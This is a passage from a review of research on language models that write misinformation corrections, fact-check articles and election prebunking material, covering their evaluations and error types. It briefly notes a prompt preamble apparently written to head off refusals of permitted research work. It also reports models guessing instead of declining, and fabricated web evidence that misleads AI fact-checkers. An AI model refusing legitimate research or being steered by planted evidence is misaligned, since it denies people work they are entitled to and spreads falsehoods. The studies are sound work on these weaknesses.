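Some refutations gave true facts that didn't address the myth. One myth was that the climate depends on innumerable variables and CO2 is only one of them. Mixtral replied that rising CO2 is a significant factor because it traps heat, and cited NASA and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The lay raters gave this reply the top score. The expert gave it the lowest, because the myth was really about whether anyone can model such a complicated system, and the reply doesn't mention models.

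The team thinks specific details distracted the lay raters, who overlooked the missing connection to the myth. The instructions may have made this worse. Mixtral's prompt asked for numbers and recognized institutions, and the scoring guide counted "credible" and "concrete" as signs of a sticky fact worth the third point. But a fact was supposed to earn that point only if it was also relevant, and raters had to work out the myth's argument to judge that. They also had a list of definitions to help them with fallacies but no similar help with facts.

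If a refutation makes a true statement that doesn't address what the myth explains, the myth remains the reader's only explanation, much as it did after a bare retraction in the warehouse experiments.

Another problem was vague facts. PaLM 2 answered the myth that climate change is a rebranded hoax by defining climate change and adding that humans cause it. Some lay raters called this irrelevant, but others thought it was simple and to the point.

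### Limits of the test

The test was small, with twenty myths and one expert, and all three models date from early 2024 or before. The system assumed that every input was false, and the team never tested whether it could tell a myth from a true statement, so it would presumably have written refutations of accurate statements about the climate too. The stronger models did well on common myths such as "CO2 is plant food", which people have already debunked many times online. For rarer myths, such as a claim that hurricane-related flooding in the United States shows no trend, they sometimes chose irrelevant facts or the wrong fallacy. Zanartu and colleagues concluded that the system was unfit for broad deployment and released it as a research tool.

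All 60 texts followed the layout, but it is less clear how useful the layout is. According to *Just Asking Questions* (2025), a study of chatbots and conspiracy theories, truth sandwiches correct beliefs but work less well than ordinary debunks, which often put the false claim first. However, readers are more receptive to truth sandwiches and less suspicious of the people who write them. The systems in the rest of this section write ordinary replies, short notes or full articles instead.

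### Grounding the text in a fact base

A model that writes without sources can get facts wrong, and it has no information about events after its training. The usual remedy is to give it a fact base, a set of trusted documents, and tell it to write only what they support. Programs often search a larger collection for the relevant passages first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

Xu, Zhang and Deng (2025), in *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques*, set out two conditions that a grounded refutation has to meet:

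- It is faithful to the evidence, meaning that the evidence supports every statement in it.
- It refutes the misinformation, meaning that it shows every false statement in the claim to be false.

They give the example of a claim that 122,000 people in Australia are sleeping rough. According to official figures, 122,494 people were experiencing homelessness, of whom only 7,636 were sleeping rough. "Only 7,636 people were sleeping rough" is faithful to the evidence and contradicts the claim. "Official figures show that 122,494 people are homeless" is also faithful to the evidence, but it doesn't contradict the claim and might even seem to confirm it. "The real number is about 2,000" contradicts the claim, but the evidence doesn't support it.

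The two conditions separate the two kinds of mistake that fooled the lay raters. The ice-age answer fails the first condition if the fact base includes the 1971 paper. Without that paper, the denial might pass, because the first condition checks a text only against its evidence. Mixtral's CO2 answer can meet the first condition and still fail the second.

Xu and colleagues trained three small models to check drafts against the evidence, one each for numbers, names and topic. They made most of the training examples by replacing a number or name in fact-checkers' explanations with a wrong one from the same evidence, for example 7,636 with 122,494. A larger model writes a draft, the small models identify errors, and the larger model revises the draft.

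The system with critics didn't write better refutations than simpler methods. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to score the refutations on five measures and averaged the scores. On public health claims, with the open model Vicuna as the writer, an earlier system scored 0.683 without evidence and 0.844 with it, while the system with critics scored 0.838. Across four such comparisons, it scored highest once and was within 0.02 of the best the other three times. Its advantage is speed, because the small critics produce feedback 5.6 times as fast as a large model that criticizes its own drafts. Supplying evidence improved quality the most.

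The system also scored higher on faithfulness (0.82 to 0.88) than on refutation (0.69 to 0.72). The critic that checked the topic was less accurate than the one that checked numbers, so here too relevance was harder to judge than a factual error.

### MUSE

In that test, the researchers gave the model its evidence. A system that answers new posts has to find evidence itself and decide what to trust. MUSE, which Zhou and colleagues first released in 2024, does both. They have since added a test of GPT-5.5.

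Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024) describe how MUSE works in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*. The model first turns a post into several search queries, removing opinions and emojis and separating multiple claims. MUSE downloads the search results and drops those barely related to the post. It then ranks the rest by how accurate and unbiased their publishers are, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Only 2,445 publishers qualify. Starting with the highest-ranked pages, the model extracts evidence until at least two pages refute the post or it runs out of credible pages. Finally, it explains which parts of the post are accurate and which are not, with links. For posts with images, MUSE also reads any text in the picture and identifies public figures.

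The team found that irrelevant pages led the model to make more things up, so dropping them helped accuracy as well as cost.

Fact-checking experts compared MUSE's answers to posts on X with two existing Community Notes on each post, one highly rated and one average, and with answers from GPT-4 alone. They scored each from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written it. MUSE, running on GPT-4, averaged 8.1, the highly rated notes 6.3, GPT-4 alone 5.9 and the average notes 5.2. MUSE could use only web pages published before the post, whereas people had taken an average of 14 hours to write the notes.

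The experts judged that MUSE identified everything accurate and inaccurate in only 61% of posts, though the highly rated notes did so in just 26%. This comes close to testing the second of Xu and colleagues' conditions. The experts also judged only 74% of MUSE's texts completely factual, though this was higher than the 59% for the highly rated notes.

Newer models still need retrieval. When GPT-5.5 wrote corrections without web search, 43% of its references had dead links or led to pages that did not support the text, compared with 2% for MUSE. Commercial chatbots now have web search built in, but Zhou and colleagues did not test them and object that users cannot see how these chatbots choose their sources.

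MUSE can label part of a post as accurate, so it does not treat every claim as false. But only 3% of the test posts were fully accurate, which is too few to show how often it would wrongly correct a true one. The team also didn't measure whether it refrains from correcting a post when there is too little evidence, as often happens with breaking news.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to improve on this design by searching more widely and checking relevance separately. They have used different tests and scales, so their scores measure how much each system improved on its own baseline and can't be used to rank the systems.

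*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (Anik, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed fact base with live web search. The fact base holds guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization, which is reliable but slow to change, and the search adds recent news. Separate copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, summarize the evidence, write a reply and polish it. The researchers report that the full system outperformed simpler methods on politeness, relevance, informativeness and factual accuracy. The relevance score is weak evidence, because it comes from a search-engine formula that mainly counts shared words. Mixtral's CO2 answer could score well on it because it shares many words with the myth it failed to refute.

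*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a better check. The researchers check whether a note's evidence is relevant to the post, then whether the note represents that evidence correctly, and then whether the note is helpful, stopping if it fails a step. They applied this to 1,268 Community Notes about health, half of which the site's users had rated helpful and half not helpful. Of the notes that OpenAI's o3 model wrote after searching for its own evidence, 81% passed all three steps, compared with 39% of the human notes.

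The gap exists partly because they deliberately included hundreds of human-written notes that users had rejected. Among the human notes users had approved, 73% passed, while o3's notes on the same posts passed 92% of the time. When o3 had to use the human writers' links, its rate on those posts fell to 87%, so some of its advantage came from finding better sources. Language models judged the notes and might favor text written by other models, but three human annotators who compared 100 pairs of notes preferred o3's in 87 of them.

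The check also caught people being fooled in the same way as the lay raters in the climate study. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. A human-written note answered it with a link to the association's general advice on heart disease, which does not mention COVID-19 vaccines, and users rated the note helpful. About 11% of user-approved notes failed on relevance alone.

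Models also make the mistake of citing general information that doesn't address the claim. After someone praised Kenya's new health insurance scheme from personal experience, a human contributor cited reports of delays that had disrupted care, while o3 cited a general overview of the scheme. Wu and colleagues advise against running the system without human oversight and want a person to verify the evidence for each note.

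### Full fact-checking articles

Professional fact-checkers publish full articles that must explain where a claim came from, address each way of reading it and show how the evidence leads to the verdict. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan et al., 2025) presents QRAFT, a system that writes these articles. QRAFT is given a claim, a verdict and a set of documents, so it does not have to decide what is true. A planner model extracts the key points and makes an outline. A writer drafts the article, and an editor generates ten questions about anything unclear and then requests changes, for up to five rounds.

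Editing reduced the share of links in QRAFT's articles that did not appear in the evidence from 3.5% to 1.3%. The share was 2.3% for GPT-4o-mini given a single prompt. Each QRAFT article cost about six cents.

Professional fact-checkers then rated articles on 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written them. Their ratings of whether an article was fit to publish, on a five-point scale, averaged 3.25 for QRAFT, 3.16 for a single prompt and 4.83 for the published human articles. The gap between QRAFT and the single prompt is tiny for a test of this size. The fact-checkers gave QRAFT 3.45 for how well its articles presented evidence, below the single prompt's 3.62. An automatic judge had given QRAFT 4.56 on the same five-point scale, though for a different and much larger set of claims.

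The fact-checkers mainly complained that QRAFT reported relevant data without using it to make an argument. For a claim that the CO2 in the atmosphere is natural, it stated how much CO2 comes from burning fossil fuels but never explained how this shows that people are responsible for much of it. The fact-checkers also said that a full draft saved them little time, because they would have to check every statement against its source. They would rather guide a model step by step.

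In 2026 the organizers of the CheckThat! competitions made the same task a contest, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026). Programs score each article on how well it matches a human-written one, whether its sources support the sentences that cite them, and how much of the supplied evidence it cites.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, came second of 11 teams with a system that fills in a template and has no language model write prose. For each source, it copies a sentence from the page, puts "According to" and the name of the website in front, and adds the link. A small language model only checks whether the source supports the sentence. When they had language models write the whole article instead, their score fell by 0.026 with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.070 with a 30-billion-parameter one, but they tested these on only 29 and 50 claims, respectively.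 Their final score was 0.484, and the winner's was about 0.55.

A string of quotations with links does not explain why a claim is false, and the fact-checkers found that QRAFT's articles lacked this explanation too. Such a text still came second, which suggests that the scoring rewards citing sources much more than arguing from them. Even the scoring's check on citations is doubtful, because the small model that does the judging often rejected sentences that the program had copied straight from the cited page.

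## Writing inoculation material before a rumor spreads

Readers of a refutation have usually seen the false claim already, but inoculation material has to introduce it, as a weak dose between a warning and a refutation. The writer therefore has to predict the claim. A health agency planning a vaccination campaign can do this fairly easily, because somebody will probably blame the shot for deaths that would have happened anyway. Writing the dose is harder. In Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, the political scientist Mitchell Linegar explains that readers have to understand the false claim without being persuaded by it, and that a human expert has traditionally had to work out how to do this for each new rumor.

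### One prompt for many rumors

Linegar's team put that expert work into a prompt that they could reuse. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, chose five rumors about American elections: widespread voter fraud, corrupt voter rolls, hacked machines, suspicious late changes in the count, and rigged voting equipment. For each one they took an article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumor, and cut it to two or three minutes of reading. They call this the full-exposure article. The procedure then had four steps:

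1. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the full-exposure article on voter fraud and a draft prompt. They added facts from "Rumor vs. Reality", a page on which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) answered common election rumors.
2. The model wrote an inoculation article, and people with experience of writing such articles reviewed it.
3. The researchers changed the prompt, not the article, and ran it again. They repeated this until the reviewers had no more edits.
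4. They used the finished prompt for all five rumors, swapping in a description of each rumor and its full-exposure article.

According to Linegar, it took many rounds to get the model to weaken the claims without repeating them word for word.

The prompt begins with a long preamble about the project, mostly arguments that the work is safe, ethical and useful. The preamble is probably there because a model might otherwise refuse to write election misinformation. The task description then gives the structure of the article, some guidelines and an instruction to match the style of an example, apparently the finished article on voter fraud. The table shows how the model applied these instructions to voter rolls. The Breitbart article in this case reported that 2,398 people on New Jersey's rolls had birth dates that would make them 105 or older.

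| Part | Instruction in the prompt | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarning | Briefly alert readers that election misinformation exists | Politically motivated actors spread false claims about elections, and readers may meet some around election time. |
| Weak dose | Two or three sentences of made-up news, clearly exaggerated or false, in emotional language and without specific names | A "shocking" report claims that over 10,000 voters in "Midwest State" are 150 or older, that officials are hiding it, and that dead or fictitious voters have swung elections. |
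| Refutation | Clear facts, with any numbers set against the total number of votes | Many systems enter a date such as 01/01/1900 when they lack a birth date. If 2,000 of 5 million registrations look odd, that is 0.04%. Officials regularly remove dead voters and duplicates. |
| Advice | Explain common tactics and encourage checking | Look for totals, reputable sources, emotional language and motives. |

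The rumors already existed, so "before" here means before a participant read the full-exposure article. Many participants had presumably heard some version of the rumors since 2020, and for them the inoculation article was partly a debunking.

### What "human-reviewed" meant

Linegar and colleagues report that purely AI-generated articles worked as well as human-reviewed ones. Only one article was human-reviewed, the one on voter fraud, where reviewers' comments had shaped the prompt. The model wrote the other four, the purely AI-generated articles, from the finished prompt. The group sizes in the team's slides, *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (2025), fit this, with 834 people in the "Human In The Loop" group and 3,459 in the "Only AI" group.

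The comparison is therefore between one rumor and four others. If the reviewed article did no better, review may add little, or voter fraud may be a harder rumor to dispel. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and with a group of 834 they could easily have missed a modest difference. A proper test would compare reviewed and unreviewed articles about the same rumor.

The 2024 study also had no group that read an article written by a person, as the paper acknowledges. Yet Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, write that their earlier work found no evidence that AI-written articles were less effective than human ones. In the abstract of the journal version, reprinted in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, they conclude that the human effort per rumor "can be substantially reduced" once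 the prompt is ready. That may well be true, but showing it would require a comparison with human-written articles.

The reviewers also let some problems through. The prompt asks for a short dose without names, places or exact numbers, but the voter fraud article spends several sentences on a real audit of Maricopa County, Arizona, and names the company that ran it and its chief executive. Because the prompt asks for a fabricated story, readers can't tell which of the quotations attributed to the executive are genuine. The refutation then reports that the audit's recount gave Biden 99 more votes and Trump 261 fewer, and puts the change at 0.0017% of the county's 2.1 million ballots, when the correct figure is 0.017%.

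Those Arizona numbers probably came from the model's memory, since CISA's page mostly explained general safeguards. The prompt does not restrict the model to the supplied facts. It includes a statement that the team carefully verifies all factual information, but this does not make the model check anything.

Linegar and colleagues describe the rumors as previously unseen by the AI. The prompt hadn't covered the last four rumors, but the articles dated from 2020 to 2022 and the model from 2024, so its training data very likely included both the rumors and the answers. The experiment can't show how well the prompt would work on a new rumor that nobody has investigated.

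### Turning the article into a conversation

Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, the team tested a chatbot version of the articles, this time with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It covered two topics, voter fraud and voter rolls, with two rumors on each. The researchers wanted everyone to hear roughly the same arguments, so they gave the chatbot a script and divided the work among three agents:

1. **Reading the user's message.** The first agent decides whether the message answers the last question, asks something new, disagrees or wanders off the topic. It also looks for frustration and for attempts to trick the chatbot into giving false or harmful answers.
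2. **Tracking the script.** The second agent records which question is active and whether the user has done enough to move on. It then tells the third agent to ask a follow-up, repeat the question or continue.
3. **Writing the reply.** The third agent receives these instructions, the conversation so far, the inoculation article and the CISA facts, and writes what the user sees.

In the script, the chatbot first offers a refresher on claims of election fraud. It then shares an article about the first rumor and asks for a reaction, does the same for the second, and finally asks whether the person's thinking has changed.

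A user might object that a neighbor who died last year is still on the voter rolls, which an article might not cover. The first agent would classify the message as a disagreement, the second would keep the script on the current rumor, and the third could explain that officials remove dead voters gradually to avoid deleting living ones by mistake. Linegar and colleagues add that conversation is more active than reading, which inoculation researchers generally think helps.

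The chatbot has drawbacks as well. The third agent can draw on GPT-4o's general knowledge as well as the supplied facts, and nobody can review its replies in advance, whereas an agency can read every word of an article before publishing it. Users also have to take part. Of the 4,808 people assigned to a chatbot, 31% sent fewer than three messages, even though they belonged to a survey panel and had already agreed to the study. People who chatted about election rumors were slightly less likely to send at least three messages (67%) than the control group (71%), whose chatbot talked about voting plans and the voting rights of people with felony convictions.

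The team predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. Only 624 people were assigned to articles, so the study could detect only a large difference, and it found none. In a simple comparison, articles lowered belief in the rumor by 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and chatbots lowered it by 0.29. Chatbots raised confidence in the national vote by about 0.2 points, while articles barely changed it. Either difference between articles and chatbots could be due to chance.

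An article is the sensible choice for a rumor with a short answer because it costs less and is easier to check than a chatbot. A chatbot seems better suited to people who have questions of their own. Betsy Sinclair, one of the researchers, describes election officials answering call after call about rumors, and a chatbot would probably help most with those calls.

### One claim or a general technique

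Each article by Linegar and colleagues refutes a particular rumor and ends with general advice, such as being wary of sensational language and anonymous sources. The advice does not fit the material very well. The Breitbart story about New Jersey is written in flat news prose and attributes precise numbers to a named organization, so a reader looking for emotional language would probably not suspect it. The explanation of placeholder dates is much more useful against that story.

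The control group read an article about remote work that the model had written in the same format, including advice to distrust sensationalized claims and look for reputable data. On average, its members still believed the election rumors more after reading the Breitbart articles. This is a weak test of technique-based inoculation because the advice was about city planning, but it suggests that a paragraph of general caution doesn't do much by itself.

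Technique-based inoculation works better when the message teaches only the technique. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg et al., 2026) tested three short videos on 19,735 people. Each video taught viewers to recognize one tactic, either scapegoating, taking things out of context or discrediting opponents. The videos had reached over 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. They made people slightly better at telling manipulative posts from ordinary ones, and the 50-second versions worked more consistently than the 20-second ones.

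Some fallacies are harder to teach without side effects. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) tested three videos about fallacies, one of them on moving the goalposts, which means demanding new evidence whenever someone meets the last demand. Unlike the other two, that video appeared to make people distrust relevant content even when it didn't contain the fallacy. Perhaps viewers have trouble telling this fallacy from a reasonable request for more evidence.

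A model could teach a fallacy interactively, and the three-agent design would need little change. The script would have the chatbot present a misleading argument, ask the user what is wrong with it, and respond to the answer. In the vaccine case, the chatbot could show the argument about deaths after a shot and then ask how many people would have died anyway. Writing the correct answer into the script would be safer than letting the model work it out, because general models have often named the wrong fallacy in climate claims. Linegar and colleagues' chatbot presents refutations and asks for reactions instead of asking users to find the fallacy, so results from it can't show whether practice with a model teaches people to spot a fallacy on their own.

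### How strong to make the weak dose

A writer can weaken a claim by shortening or exaggerating it, and the prompt includes instructions to do both. Exaggeration makes the claim easy to refute and unlikely to persuade anyone, but it can also change the argument.

The refutation in the hacking message does not answer the main point of the full-exposure article that readers saw next. That Breitbart article reported that some voting machines print a voter's choices as a bar code that people can't read, so a hacker could change the code without the voter noticing. It quoted a federal judge who thought the risk was real. In the model's weak dose, a whistleblower watches foreign hackers change thousands of votes with a click, and the refutation covers testing and certification but not bar codes. The refutation also argues that large-scale hacking would leave statistical anomalies. That argument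 is risky because readers will soon hear about anomalies, which take up most of the Breitbart article on voter fraud.

The article on voting equipment has a similar gap. It was meant to prepare readers for a story about Antrim County, Michigan, where the first results wrongly showed Biden ahead until officials corrected them. The model invented another whistleblower, this time with proof of secret vote-flipping software, and called the claims "entirely false". The article acknowledged near the end that isolated errors happen, but it never explained the Antrim County error that readers were about to see.

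McGuire's students were no better protected against arguments that their refutation had left out, at least when the attack came in the same session. A dose should therefore contain the real argument at its real strength, in a sentence or two. For the vaccine rumor, that would be "thousands of people died within two weeks of the shot", without an invented cover-up. None of the experiments in this section varied the strength of the dose, so this advice rests on the older research and on the mismatches above. Newer models would probably follow the prompt more closely, but the prompt asks for exaggeration, so that wouldn't help.

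### Whether to warn readers

The forewarning has more direct evidence against it than any other part of inoculation. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with human-written messages.

The first experiment took place in the United States just before the 2022 midterm elections, with almost 3,800 people. One group read about Republican officials and judges who had affirmed Biden's 2020 victory. Another read a prebunk with an introduction and four short articles adapted from CISA's page, each contrasting a rumor with a fact about election security. A third group read about unrelated subjects, such as hiking. According to the preprint by Carey and colleagues, each of the four prebunking articles opened with a warning that began, "Some politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics to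 confuse voters".

Both messages increased the share of people who accepted Biden as the rightful winner. The share was 71.8% in the control group, 75.4% after the prebunk and 76.1% after the Republican endorsements. Among Republicans, it was 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.8%, respectively.

The second experiment repeated this in Brazil with over 2,900 people, a few weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed the Congress building. The endorsements came mostly from Bolsonaro's allies, and the facts came from Brazil's electoral court. Confidence in the 2022 election rose from 56.6% in the control group to 63.4% after the prebunk and 64.2% after the endorsements. Belief in false statements about the election fell from 29.4% to 23.6% after the prebunk and 27.3% after the endorsements. The prebunk, which included a forewarning, improved every outcome the team measured.

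Only the third experiment tested the forewarning's effect separately. In January 2023, about 2,000 people from the first study read the prebunk with the forewarning, the same prebunk without it, or an unrelated text. The prebunk had a statistically significant effect on five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud without the forewarning, and on none of them with it.

| Share of people who | Unrelated text | Prebunk with forewarning | Prebunk without forewarning |
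|---|---|---|---|
| Believed false statements about elections | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Believed them, among Republicans | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| Were confident in the 2022 election | 86.8% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Were confident in the 2024 election | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.5% |

Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts produced the effect, not the warning. When they directly compared the versions with and without a forewarning, the two differed significantly on only one of six measures, and both clearly reduced belief in false statements. The result is often summarized as prebunking working only without a forewarning, which is too strong, because an effect can reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another even when the two are nearly the same size. Confidence had little room to improve because about half of the participants had given the highest possible answer before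 reading anything.

The evidence that the warning made the prebunk less effective is stronger for Republicans. In an exploratory analysis, the prebunk lowered their belief in false statements significantly less when it came with a forewarning. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Notre Dame's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear they might be misled can become more skeptical of the message itself. The wording may have contributed, since a Republican might reasonably think that "politically-motivated groups" meant Republicans. The five articles from Linegar and colleagues' prompt have the same weakness, because they all open with the same two sentences, which blame "politically motivated actors" for false claims about elections.

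According to inoculation theory, the warning is supposed to make people feel that their beliefs are under threat, so that they pay attention to the refutation and are ready to resist misinformation when they see it. Biddlestone and colleagues, for example, credit the effect of their videos to forewarning viewers about manipulation tactics. But participants in the third experiment saw no misinformation after the treatment, though Carey and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation studies often show it directly afterward. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the warning helped people resist something like a Breitbart article. Linegar and colleagues' participants did read a Breitbart article, but everyone in the treatment group had also received the warning. Neither team varied the warning and then exposed people to misinformation.

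*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* comes closer to that test, although its warning was about a source rather than a claim. In one experiment, 620 Americans read a normal or a misleading article, and some first received a message designed to lower their trust in AI. According to a summary by the science news site Scimex, the message reduced trust in AI-generated information but did not seem to reduce the misleading article's influence, whereas debunking the article afterward did.

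On this evidence, a writer with room for either a warning or another fact should choose the fact. A warning that describes the trick ("you may see deaths after vaccination counted as deaths from it") is probably safer than one that accuses a group, because it contains part of the refutation. A model can write both versions with little extra effort, so an organization could also test them on a small sample of its audience.

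### Losing the fact base

If the facts matter most, their source is the weakest point of these systems. The American experiments by Linegar and colleagues and by Carey and colleagues both relied on CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page. The Trump administration has since removed it, according to Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*. Linegar and colleagues point readers to a web archive copy saved in January 2025.

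An archived copy is enough to repeat an experiment, but it is less useful for answering new rumors because nobody updates it, and its description of election procedures can become wrong when a state changes its law. Losing the page also weakens texts that cite the agency. The model's article on hacking, for instance, says that CISA's experts have consistently found no evidence of manipulated results. A reader who looks for the agency's page on election rumors will now find that the government has taken it down, which people spreading rumors could easily present as evidence of a cover-up or a change of mind.

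Carey and colleagues suggest that voting rights groups could use material from the National Association of State Election Directors or the National Conference of State Legislatures instead. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Scientific American that Washington no longer acts in good faith on elections, which would make even a restored page a doubtful source. If an official website began to promote a rumor, a program that automatically trusted the site would write fluent inoculation messages against the truth.

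An organization can partly protect itself by keeping dated copies of its documents, drawing on several independent institutions and having a person approve any change to the fact base. Linegar and colleagues have released a public tool that drafts prebunking articles from trusted facts, and they are working with state officials on chatbots that answer from each state's own laws and procedures. State sources are closer to the people who run elections, and one administration can't remove them all at once. But the team would have to maintain many fact bases instead of one, and an answer that is correct in Georgia could be wrong in Michigan.

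## Errors in machine-written corrections and how to check for them

A model can make the same mistakes as a human writer, but it makes them in fluent prose and can repeat them across thousands of messages. It may refute a true claim, invent a fact or source, or rely on outdated information or planted evidence. These errors show up in different ways, so a check that catches one can miss the others.

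### Refuting a true claim

Many systems that write refutations treat every claim they receive as false. If the detector flags a true claim by mistake, the model argues against it. For example, someone might correctly post that Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine caused rare blood clots, and a model told to debunk vaccine myths could reply with reassuring statistics about vaccines in general.

Models that judge a claim before correcting it still fail to confirm some true claims. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two chatbots built on GPT-5.1, with web search, on recent political headlines. Depending on the chatbot and the experiment, the chatbots confirmed 80% to 91% of the true headlines and called the rest false or unverifiable.

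The text of a correction gives little sign that its verdict is wrong. The chatbots' first replies always opened with a verdict, 99.6% kept to the 300-word limit, and 93.8% of those required to cite three sources did so. Software can check all of these features, but a reply can have them and still reach the wrong verdict. To find the error, someone has to establish whether the claim is true, preferably before reading the argument against it.

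Partly true claims are harder to correct, because a model can rightly reject the conclusion but also wrongly deny the part that is true. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, warns that rejecting true claims can suppress legitimate health information and erode trust.

### Inventing a fact or a source

Nan's review cites studies in which models made up references and clinical details. It also notes that findings about older models may overstate the problem in newer ones, which often search for sources. Even so, GPT-5.5 often gave dead or irrelevant links when it wrote corrections without web search.

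Software can find a dead link, but a working link to an irrelevant page is harder to catch because someone has to read the page. An invented number with no link may be the hardest, since nothing distinguishes it from the numbers around it. In the election experiments, reviewers who had written such articles missed a wrong percentage for Arizona's recount.

A model is most likely to invent something when it lacks a fact and answers anyway. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with questions from fields such as health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15, its rate is 50%, although it got only 15% of the questions wrong.

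The leading models differed widely in autumn 2026:

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High effort | 4% |

The first figure comes from the firm's November 2026 note *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the second and third from its October note *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The last two are the lowest rates in the current test.

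A model can answer most questions correctly and still often guess on the rest instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall result, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. By contrast, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

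The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The 51% is not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra because the firm revised the test in October. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the guessing on benchmarks that do not penalize wrong answers, which give developers a reason to train models to attempt every question.

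These rates describe models that answer from memory. A fact base reduces how often a model has to do so, but if it has no entry on a new rumor, the model again has only its memory to draw on. A model with a low rate would then be more likely to leave the question to a person.

### Relying on old information

Official advice can change after a model's training ends. Nan cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers about COVID-19 mixed accurate information with outdated guidance that ordinary readers would find hard to spot. Checking the source may not reveal such an error, because the page may exist and support the text. The page's date helps only readers who know that the advice has since changed.

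Suppose a health agency writes in March that vaccinated people are dying no more often than others, and in June its doctors confirm a rare fatal side effect. If the model kept writing replies from the March document, they would match their source but mislead people. He et al. limited their chatbots' searches to pages published after January 1, 2025. This cutoff keeps out old news but can also exclude older documents that are still correct.

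DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside information, the standard models had average F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited any pages. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

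That last result is weaker evidence of fact-checking ability than it seems, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right one could copy the answer. Copying a verdict is useful when an old claim returns, but a new rumor has no article to find. The researchers call this the "breaking news problem" and say they did not test it. All their models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better from memory.

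### Trusting planted evidence

A program that searches the web can also find pages written to deceive it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,800 false claims on subjects such as health, technology and sports. Seven models rated each claim's credibility from 1 to 5, first without evidence and then with fabricated evidence that another model had written and polished.

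Without evidence, the models mostly rejected the claims. With the polished evidence, their ratings rose by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating went from 1.94 to 3.91. Crude fabrications didn't have this effect (GPT-5 rated the same claims 1.72), but a single polished item raised its ratings by 85%. The polished evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, and often made them riskier.

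The test is harsh on the models in that they had to rate each claim along with the evidence and could not look for anything that contradicted it. The results therefore show what can happen once a model has been given false evidence, but not how often a search would return it. Human experts also judged about 90% of the fabricated evidence credible.

Warnings helped. The researchers had another model describe what the evidence seemed designed to make people believe, and placed this description before the evidence. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims then fell from 3.91 to between 2.81 and 3.51, depending on which model wrote the warnings, but remained well above 1.94. Every claim in the test was false, so the test did not measure whether such warnings would also make a model doubt honest evidence.

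A correction based on planted evidence can pass most checks, because its links work and every sentence agrees with its source. A checker also has to find out who published the source and whether anyone independent reports the same thing. An organization can remove most of this risk by restricting the model to a fact base the organization has chosen, as long as nobody can add a document without approval.

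### What wrong verdicts did to readers

The main evidence that machine-written fact-checks can harm readers comes from an experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines. Half were true and half were false, and each half was split evenly between headlines favorable to Democrats and headlines favorable to Republicans. The researchers asked some participants whether they believed each headline was accurate and the others whether they would share it, because asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share.

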